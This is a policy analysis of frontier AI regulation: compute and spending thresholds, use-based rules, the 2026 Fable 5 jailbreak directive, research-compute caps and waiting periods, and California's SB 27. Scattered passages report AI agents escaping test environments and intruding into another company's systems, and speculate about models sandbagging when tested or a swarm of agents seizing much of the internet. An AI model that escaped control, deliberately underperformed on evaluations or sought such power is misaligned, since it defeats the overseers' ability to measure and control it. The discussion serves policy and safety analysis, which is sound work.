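If risk depends on use, the natural regulators seem to be the authorities that already oversee each field. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that most high-risk sectors have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. A bank that refuses loans on the basis of race breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

Safety engineers also usually judge risk by use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather. The paper calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns what a model might do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali, of Vanderbilt University, extends the approach to markets. He would break AI into its parts and apply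 rules that have worked before, such as those that stopped railways from abusing their control over coal transport.

Regulators in each field know what harm looks like there, and can compare an AI system with the people or machines it replaces. But a rule for a whole sector can be as crude as a compute threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling all of insurance "high-risk", since one insurer may use AI to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms. A general-purpose agent that both books travel and moves money doesn't clearly belong to any one sector.

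### Three cases

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best example in support of the objection. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay sums they couldn't afford. A scoring system helped choose which claims officials would check, and it rated applicants without Dutch nationality as higher risk. Officials also treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded all the money back. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

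Regulators could not have found this system by measuring its training. Suppose a developer fits a scoring model with 100 factors by going through a million past cases 100 times. By the rule of thumb, this takes about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, which one H100 chip could do in less than a thousandth of a second. Any threshold low enough to cover such a model would also cover millions of spreadsheets. The system was dangerous because of the power officials had over the families it flagged.

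The scandal gives less support, however, to relying on existing law. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. The necessary rules existed, but for years they failed to protect the parents. Regulation by application needs officials who look for abuses, and in this case the abuser was a government agency.

Small specialised biology models are a difficult case for both sides. They can be important without being expensive. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AlphaFold made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record-breaking computation. Hooker reports that the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the separate biology threshold in Biden's order sixfold but didn't seem clearly riskier than earlier models. Training at that scale would cost about $830,000 at $2 a chip-hour.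 A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training set.

Rules on use would apply when somebody tries to turn a design into a physical organism or poison. Screening DNA orders works regardless of how much the model cost, and it would be useful even if AI had never existed. But a screen that looks for known dangerous sequences may miss a new one, and some customers may find a supplier that doesn't screen. Direct tests of what the model can design would fill part of this gap, while oversight of training spending would help little.

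The third case is a general model that its developer never releases and uses only for its own research. It has no customers and belongs to no regulated sector, so most laws on applications wouldn't apply to it. But it could still be stolen, escape, or help build a more capable successor. One of the models in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased, and the break-in happened during a test. Heavy spending on chips is one of the few signs of such a project that outsiders can see.

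A defender of use-based rules could answer that research inside a company is also a use, which a law could regulate like any other. But officials would still need to know which companies to inspect. A research-spending threshold is one way to choose them, so a use-based rule could also rely on a spending threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted much of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), they and three members of the AI Futures Project agree that independent auditors should regularly evaluate systems during training, not only at the end. They also agree that rapid gains in ability would be dangerous if they happened in secret, and that governments should watch for them.

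### Can a government have both?

The simplest reply is that a government can regulate both large developers and risky uses. The EU AI Act sets duties for large models and separate duties for certain uses of AI, including decisions about public benefits, whatever the system's size. Heim and Koessler call compute thresholds one tool among many and not sufficient alone. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct response to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some precautions belong in the model and others where people use it. For example, a developer can protect its model's parameters from theft, but a hospital that uses the model can't do this on the developer's behalf.

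This reply works for scrutiny, since a report from Anthropic doesn't stop a hospital from improving its security. It works less well for limits, because a government can't both promote and ban the same models. Narayanan and Kapoor would promote open-weight models so that defenders everywhere can use them, while people who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence may want to ban them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their policy could make a superintelligence harder to control.

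Supporters of spending thresholds also reply that their argument concerns superintelligence, not every harm from AI. If that is the claim, the Dutch system is not a counterexample, because it caused a different kind of harm. But if supporters present a law on frontier developers as general protection against AI, Newsom's warning about a false sense of security applies to them.

### Facts and priorities

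Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. The AI Futures Project expects progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experience to slow progress, and doubt that simply enlarging language models in a laboratory can produce AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. They agree that such a system, if it arrived within the next decade, would not be a normal technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends their framework, but only for the period before some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

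The two sides also disagree about how a dangerous system would gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give AI important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so a system that ignored common sense would fail early. OpenAI's agents complicate this argument, because they reached another company's systems while still being tested. But the intrusion injured nobody, which fits the view that such failures give people time to learn.

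Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and they worry about power concentrating in a few companies or governments. Someone who gives more weight to human extinction may accept both the restrictions and the concentration of power to reduce a small chance of it. Hooker raises the more practical concern that governments have few technical experts, and a specialist reviewing frontier models can't spend that time investigating a benefits system. She asks governments to say openly which future risks justify assigning experts to frontier models, so that the public can weigh those risks against the harm AI is already doing.

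## Whether governments can act in time

Knowing which companies might build superintelligence helps only if governments can do something useful before it exists, which is premise 5. This premise is especially important because the share of the risk that scrutiny removes was the only input in the expected-cost calculation that could turn the benefit into a loss.

### Too early or too late

A government that regulates a new technology early has to guess what the technology will become. If it waits until it knows, the harm may already have happened. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British academic who described it in 1980.

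Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping. Personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. Bad early rules also tend to last, since it is hard for a government to change course once it has committed itself. Winter and Bullock think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because cheap nuclear electricity would have reduced air pollution.

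Institutions often underestimate exponential growth until late, which makes waiting especially risky. For over a decade the International Energy Agency predicted that growth in solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. In AI, the length of the programming tasks that models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. At that rate, task length grows almost tenfold in 23 months, the time California took to go from its first frontier AI bill to a law in force.

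IFP proposes that governments work out now which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them, but restrict no company until it crosses one. The government would then push that company to move computing and staff to other work, such as safety research or serving customers. The plan requires someone to notice when a company crosses a threshold, and IFP says policymakers are poorly equipped to measure how fast AI research is changing.

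### Building the capacity first

Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to build authority and expertise before they write strict rules. A government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure places to test models, and draft legal powers flexible enough for a technology nobody can predict. If officials begin only when the danger is unmistakable, they will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

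In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) applies the argument to the US federal government. He thinks AI may have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two. Serious regulation may then be necessary, and he doubts that states could carry it out. For example, Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed standards for auditors. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who will then compete to cause them the least trouble. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

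The sums proposed for government oversight are small. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so $84 million would cover less than two days of that spending.

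Misuse of power is a bigger concern than the expense, though. An office that can read a company's internal test results and stop its releases can also punish a company the president dislikes, and later officials will inherit its powers. It may come to rely on the largest developers for staff and advice, and write rules that suit them. One of IFP's five criteria for policy is that a government should avoid creating a regulator that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Winter and Bullock leave this danger out when they say the cost of their approach would be measurable in taxpayers' money.

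Their best reply is that a government without a suitable law may still use whatever powers it has in a crisis. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026.

### How long governments have taken

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The draft mostly covered particular uses of AI, and the political agreement of December 2023 added the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Those models' developers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act thus faced both halves of the dilemma, because its first draft came too early to foresee the models that now matter most, and the power to enforce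 its rules for them came 63 months after the proposal and 32 months after the agreement on the threshold.

California was quicker. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its lighter successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The process was faster partly because SB 53 dropped the provisions that companies had fought hardest.

| Measure | Proposed or announced | Start | Months | Can officials compel a company? |
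|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | Yes |
| SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | Yes, mainly to disclose |
| Executive order on AI security | June 2026 | June 2026 | 0 | No |
| Commerce Department directive to Anthropic | June 2026 | June 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| White House accord, outside auditors | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 | No |
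| SB 27 | December 2026 | April 2027, if it passes | 4 | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, most provisions | December 2026 | 18 months after it passes | At least 18 | Yes |

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it asks frontier developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, though they may refuse. It also tells security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' abilities.

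The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary, so a company that misses the deadlines set under it will not have broken the law. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) According to Amodei, the accord called for steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since set 31 December as the deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire the auditors and form internal safety teams by that date. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against.

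Three bills before Congress would go further, and Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, or limit the inputs to their development, which could include computation. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the bill's provisions would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress had passed the draft the week it appeared, those provisions would not start until June 2028. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, most of the bill would take effect after the development it is meant to control.

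### The Fable 5 directive

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that a government can also act in a day. On the evening of Friday 12 June, ten days after the executive order, it told Anthropic by letter that the company would need a licence before any foreign national could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not identify foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

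The cause was a jailbreak. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to its restricted hacking abilities. Lau and colleagues recount that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing them. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who read the findings said people had only asked the model what any defender would ask. CEPA, a think tank, points out that both American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

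Commerce relied on export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods or technology abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets Commerce require a licence when something might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

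Both legal grounds were doubtful. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its parameters or code, as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it didn't yet have that power. The regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that export rules don't treat showing someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program. The essay argues that letting someone use a model likewise shouldn't count as handing it over just because they might copy it by distillation. The law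 professor Alan Rozenshtein was more generous to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued. White House officials said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases, according to FGS Global, a consultancy. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls, though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reconsider. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and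 Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

The ban had lasted 18 days, but it affected other companies too. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved organisations, and OpenAI agreed. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the government's review process can be after what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers by their research spending and was by then about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

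The episode supports the argument for building capacity. Officials had the power to act, but they had no agreed test for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify action, no remedy milder than a worldwide shutdown, and no procedure for hearing the company's side. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposes filling these gaps with a review agency that has its own experts, emergency powers written for AI, and safeguards against industry influence.

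The episode also supports the warning about misuse. CEPA notes that Anthropic was already in court against the same administration over another dispute. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision, but the process gave outsiders no way to rule it out. A new agency would answer to the same president, though good procedures would limit what he could do with it, as long as courts enforced them.

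### Why spending played no part

Officials issued the directive because of what Fable 5 could do, not because its training spending crossed a threshold. They would have had the same reason to act if the model had cost $1 million to train. Critics of spending thresholds can fairly argue that a government can restrict a dangerous model without knowing what it cost.

But the case doesn't show that governments can do without a first filter, because Fable 5 was a famous product from one of the largest developers and officials didn't have to search for it. It also doesn't show that capability triggers work well, since the government reviewed the model, let it through, and changed its mind when the public was using it. If a company had kept a model with the same ability for its own research, Amazon would have had nothing to report. Spending could at least have shown officials, months earlier, which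 few companies they needed a tested procedure for.

Anthropic is also above every research-spending threshold that anyone has seriously proposed, so we can't tell from this case which trigger is better. A cheap open-weight model with the same abilities would have been a better test, but officials would have struggled to find a remedy, because nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded.

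### Capping the share of research

The directive stopped people from using finished models. By autumn, several proposals aimed to slow the development of new ones. They start from a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better individually by not cooperating. A developer may want all companies to slow down but refuse to do it alone because its rivals would overtake it. Some agreements between competitors also raise legal problems, which is one reason Amodei wants government support for them.

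One solution is to cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. The company can use the rest to serve customers, study safety or watch for misuse, so it still earns money from its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap of 15%. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check.

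In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for this kind of research. A 15% cap would cut that to less than a quarter of what it was. But if the company's total computing grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending recently has, its research computing returns to the old level after about 12.6 months (log(64/15) ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.05 years). It then grows as fast as it would have without the cap, so the cap delays growth by a little over a year but doesn't stop it. Larsen and Dean also roughly estimate a delay of about a year for a cap that starts in January 2027. They don't expect a year to be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

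Separating safety computing jobs from capability ones is hard, because research on making a model reliable often makes it more useful too, and a company will want to call as much of its work "safety" as it can. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested making companies publish the code and results from the computing they count as safety research, with a few exceptions. A company that hid capability research there would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its rivals. But a company might then avoid using its best methods in safety work, because it would have to reveal them.

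### Waiting periods and the speed limit

A waiting period instead sets a minimum time between generations of models when each one helps build the next. After a developer finishes training a model, it may test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but may not use it for AI research until the period ends. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 90-day wait at most four a year, and the nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August at most four in three years.

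A waiting period has the largest effect if AI can improve itself quickly. If people still do most of the research, withholding the newest model from them for a few months slows the work only slightly. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement is coming could therefore accept a waiting period more easily than a cap, which slows research from the first day whether or not they are right. The public would also get each model before the company's own research programme did, which reverses the usual order and gives society time to see what the model can do.

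In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period, which he calls a speed limit, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. It is one of five elements he wants in any AI law. The others are risk assessments, testing that can block a model, evaluators working inside the companies, and capability thresholds that a developer could not pass until its safety and security had improved to match. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which it describes as an experiment. The company thus asks for a wait four to six times as long when its rivals have to observe it too, as a company in a prisoner's dilemma would.

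Amodei still rejects a full pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and delay great benefits. He dismissed slowing down in 2023 but supports it now because he thinks researchers can finally study the behaviour they need to prevent. Models in 2023 couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so extra time would have taught researchers little about preventing either. He believes another year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. After the Hugging Face intrusion, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but thinks Amodei is too confident that careful management can make the risks small.

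### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a cap with a waiting period. AB 1, introduced the same day, would extend SB 53 to models above 10^25 FLOP, place evaluators inside large developers and let the state suspend a model's training, use or release. The state's attorney general sponsors both bills. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. In April, Winter and Bullock had written that moratoriums and similar measures had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They may still be right, but by December such bills had official sponsors.

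SB 27 covers "very large frontier developers", which are companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The cap and the wait would begin on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the size of one and the length of the other blank. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum share of computing for safety. Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing, with figures on their models' abilities and surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work.

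The timetable is very tight. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January, which leaves 87 days. SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, and a bill usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to take effect sooner. If SB 27 moved at SB 53's speed, its main provisions would probably start in January 2028. All the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

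Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it and estimate that it might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically". They worry most that neither restriction covers models below 10^25 FLOP. A developer could do its research with a new model just under that limit while it waits out the period on its large models.

How much this would help the developer depends on how fast training methods improve. If the wait is nine months and the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP matches one trained with 2.3 × 10^25 nine months earlier. At tenfold a year it matches one of 5.6 × 10^25, and at MIRI's sixtyfold, one of 2.2 × 10^26. Nesov guessed that an Opus 4 model took 7.5 × 10^25. If so, the exempt model would fall a little short of it at the tenfold rate and easily beat it at the sixtyfold rate. Lifland and colleagues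 think progress is probably already fast enough to make the wait ineffective, and recommend removing or changing the exemption.

The spending trigger has the same weakness, because only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts toward the $1 billion. A company that spent $5 billion on models just below that line would have no qualifying spending. The main advantage of a research-spending test was that it didn't depend on the size of any one model, and this wording removes much of that advantage.

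Enforcement would also start late, because independent auditors would not have to verify the companies' reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. The state would have no power to audit them in the meantime. Each company could choose how to count its operations, so it could pick the method that made its research share look smallest. It could also let a start-up do the research using its newest model, outside both restrictions. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is higher, but the bill doesn't yet give the percentage. A fine of $1 million a day would equal about 2% of what Anthropic spent per day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

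### Objections to slowing down

The charge of regulatory capture is weaker here than it was for reporting rules, because SB 27 would restrict the largest developers and leave their smaller rivals free, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *RTFB*. He supports the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. An OpenAI employee known as Roon likes other parts of the bill but is wary of capping a fraction of a company's computing.

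Misuse is a more serious concern, but numerical rules make it harder. A 15% cap applies to every company above the threshold, so a government can't easily use it against one it dislikes. Lifland and colleagues made this argument in August, when they compared caps with a system in which assessors judge how risky each company is. Such a system could reward careful companies, but it would leave far more to officials' discretion. SB 27 has elements of both, since the powers that begin in July 2027 would let a state office decide what limits to impose.

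Slowing AI research also has drawbacks, which grow as AI becomes more useful. IFP warns that a delay could hold up new medicines and economic growth, and says the evidence for rapid self-improvement is mixed. Anthropic's figures showed an acceleration, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests did not. IFP would therefore prepare the means to slow research and use them only if the danger became clear. It also fears that without such preparation, a frightened public will demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

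Congress may override state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would do so for three years, and Newsweek reports that it could conflict with parts of the California package. The three newer federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place, and Amodei now agrees that federal law should mainly set a minimum.

The most common objection is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the first superintelligence may be Chinese, built under rules that no American legislature can influence. Parekh notes that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A single 90-day wait fits within that lead, but the wait would recur with each generation. A year's delay could use up the whole lead.

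Supporters answer that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers have learned from American models through distillation, and may steal methods or parameters. If American models were weaker, there would be less to copy. For a nine-month lead to survive a twelve-month American delay, this effect would have to slow Chinese companies by more than three months. A slowdown that large is plausible for companies that depend heavily on copying, but nobody has measured the effect, and it would shrink as Chinese research improved. Amodei would also tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which slow China without slowing American AI companies.

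The objection hardly applies to scrutiny, since writing a monthly report takes almost no resources away from a company's research. Only an agreement with China could fully answer it for caps and waiting periods, and such an agreement is a long way off. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

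## What evidence would decide between the two sides

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions that somebody could answer by measuring or counting:

1. How closely does training spending track what a model can do?
2. How many models with dangerous abilities fall below each threshold?
3. Do serious incidents come mainly from the largest spenders?
4. How accurate have the developers' dated forecasts been?
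5. Have the reports that laws require changed any government decision?

Questions 1 to 3 test whether spending identifies the right companies. Question 4 tests how far the developers can be believed, and question 5 tests whether scrutiny does any good. By December 2026 there was enough data to partly answer question 1, but very little for the others.

### Does spending track ability?

Supporters of a spending filter predict that models trained with more computation score higher, and that the companies with the largest research budgets have the best models. Critics predict that both of these relationships are weak, especially near a threshold, where regulators have to decide who is covered.

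Testing this requires a single number for general ability. One test can't supply it for long, because models soon score close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines nearly 40 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A model's expected score on a test depends on the model's ability C, the test's difficulty D, and a slope a, which is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones:

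expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the difficulties, slopes and abilities that best fit all the known results at once. If a test had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 (invented values), a model with an ability of 140 would score 27%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 170 would score 88%. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

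When the training method stays the same, computation predicts ability well. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with shared training methods. On logarithmic scales, a straight line fitted the results reasonably well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of computation.

Computation is a much weaker predictor of scores when methods differ. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and uses a broad test of knowledge instead of Epoch's index. Computation explained most of the differences at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. Even within one company, the less efficient models needed 41 times as much computation as the more efficient ones to reach the same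 score, so one might use 10^26 FLOP and another 2.4 × 10^24. That gap is wider than the one between California's threshold and the EU's.

Developers also differed in how efficiently they used computation. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from how computation was counted. Microsoft has trained small models on text that larger models wrote, but the data count only the small models' own training computation (6 × parameters × tokens), not the computation used by the larger models.

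Reasoning training makes loss a less reliable predictor of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses the problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. If Epoch's rule about 5 points holds here, o1 could handle tasks about eight times as long. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

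Researchers have even less data on research spending. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is larger than Anthropic's, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, according to the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026). But two companies are too few to show a pattern, and both budgets include the cost of serving customers.

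Secrecy is the main obstacle to settling the dispute. Epoch AI knows far less about the training compute of closed models than of open ones, especially for recent models. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but gave no totals. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous years. Without the training compute of each model, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI spent more or found better methods. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, which may not be typical of other text.

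Release dates also complicate the comparison, because newer models are usually trained with both more compute and better methods. Epoch AI warns that ability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. A fair comparison would include only models released within, say, six months of each other.

For a law aimed at superintelligence, a simpler check may be enough. If the ten highest-scoring models each year keep coming from companies that spend more than $1 billion on research, critics should accept that the filter works for the companies it is meant to cover, even if the data are messy for lower-scoring models. If two or three of the ten come from companies below that level, supporters should stop relying on the filter alone. The index can't show whether the filter works for biological weapons, because a specialised model can be very capable in its field and still score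 low.

### How many dangerous models fall below the threshold?

Supporters expect few models below a well-chosen threshold to show dangerous abilities and critics expect many, but nobody has counted them. Testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute have found hacking skills in some open-weight models, but they chose which models to test, and the developers haven't always published how much computation they used in training. To count these models, an evaluator would have to give the same test to every model above a low floor, perhaps 10^23 FLOP, and find out how much computation went into each one that succeeded.

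The answer would also depend on when the models are counted. If an expensive model is the first to pass a test, in January, and nine cheap models pass it by December, the share of capable models below the threshold rises from zero to 90%. Supporters could quote the January figure and critics the December one. A more useful measure would be the time between the first success above the threshold and the first below it. If cheap models sometimes pass first, the filter fails even as an early warning. If they pass a year later, officials have a year to prepare. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is only a rough substitute for this measure, because some open-weight models are expensive to train.

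Such a count is imprecise when few models succeed. If 2 of 20 successful models are below the threshold, the observed share is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. A government with that result couldn't tell whether its threshold misses very few dangerous models or nearly a third of them.

Test results may be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. If more capable models are better at this, testers will underrate the expensive models most, and the share of dangerous models that fall below the threshold will look larger than it is.

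### Do incidents come mainly from the largest spenders?

Supporters predict that accidents such as escapes from test environments will come mainly from the largest spenders, because those companies run the most capable models on the most chips. Critics expect harm wherever people use AI carelessly or maliciously. The only companies known to have had such escapes in 2026 are very large spenders, but a rule that requires only large spenders to report escapes could produce this pattern even if smaller companies had them too.

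All the numbers in the table are invented. In this example, the law requires only large developers to report serious incidents. They report 90% of theirs, and nobody else reports any.

| Developers | Number of companies | Incidents in a year | Incidents per company | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Medium | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Small | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
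| Total | 225 | 40 | 0.18 | 9 |

Large developers caused only a quarter of the incidents, but all nine that officials see came from large developers, so officials may conclude that the rest of the industry is safe. Collecting reports for another ten years under the same rule would not correct this mistake, because incidents at other developers would still go unreported.

A large developer in the table has 20 times as many incidents as a small one, so the officials would be right to start with the large developers if inspectors can visit only a few companies. But these reports would not justify permanently exempting the rest.

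SB 53 is less one-sided than this example because every developer above 10^26 FLOP must report critical safety incidents, though the smaller of these developers face no fine if they don't. Members of the public can use the same reporting system, according to the bill summary on the law firm Sidley's website. So if an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company could report it even if the developer didn't, as long as the incident met the law's narrow definition.

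A fair comparison would also have to account for how much each company's models are used. A company with a billion users will have more incidents than one with a thousand users, even if its models are safer. Incidents per million hours of agents' work would be a better measure, but developers don't publish those hours. If every company reported its incidents and the largest spenders still had most of the escapes, critics would have to accept that this kind of danger rises with spending. Supporters would have to lower their thresholds or add a second test if medium-sized companies had a rate similar to that of the largest spenders.

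### How accurate are the forecasts?

If the developers are right, AI at or near superintelligence will appear before about 2030. Sceptics expect the predicted dates to pass without it, or the companies to redefine "superintelligence". Forecasts about superintelligence are hard to score because few include a probability or an exact definition, and most of the dates are still in the future.

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. One forecast is little evidence of accuracy, but an executive who published twenty short-term forecasts a year would soon have a track record.

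Epoch AI's capabilities index allows a test before 2030. The o1 model, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. The top score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared, and at that rate it would have reached about 169 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about four months ahead of this trend. That could be the start of an acceleration or just one good model.

The index score would rise from 174 to 188 by November 2027 at 14 points a year, or to 203 at 29 points a year, the pace METR measured for Anthropic's models. A typical index score is uncertain by only a few points, so the two paths should be easy to tell apart. ptd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that AI able to outdo top human experts would score about 210. The slower path would reach that score in mid-2029 and the faster one in early 2028.

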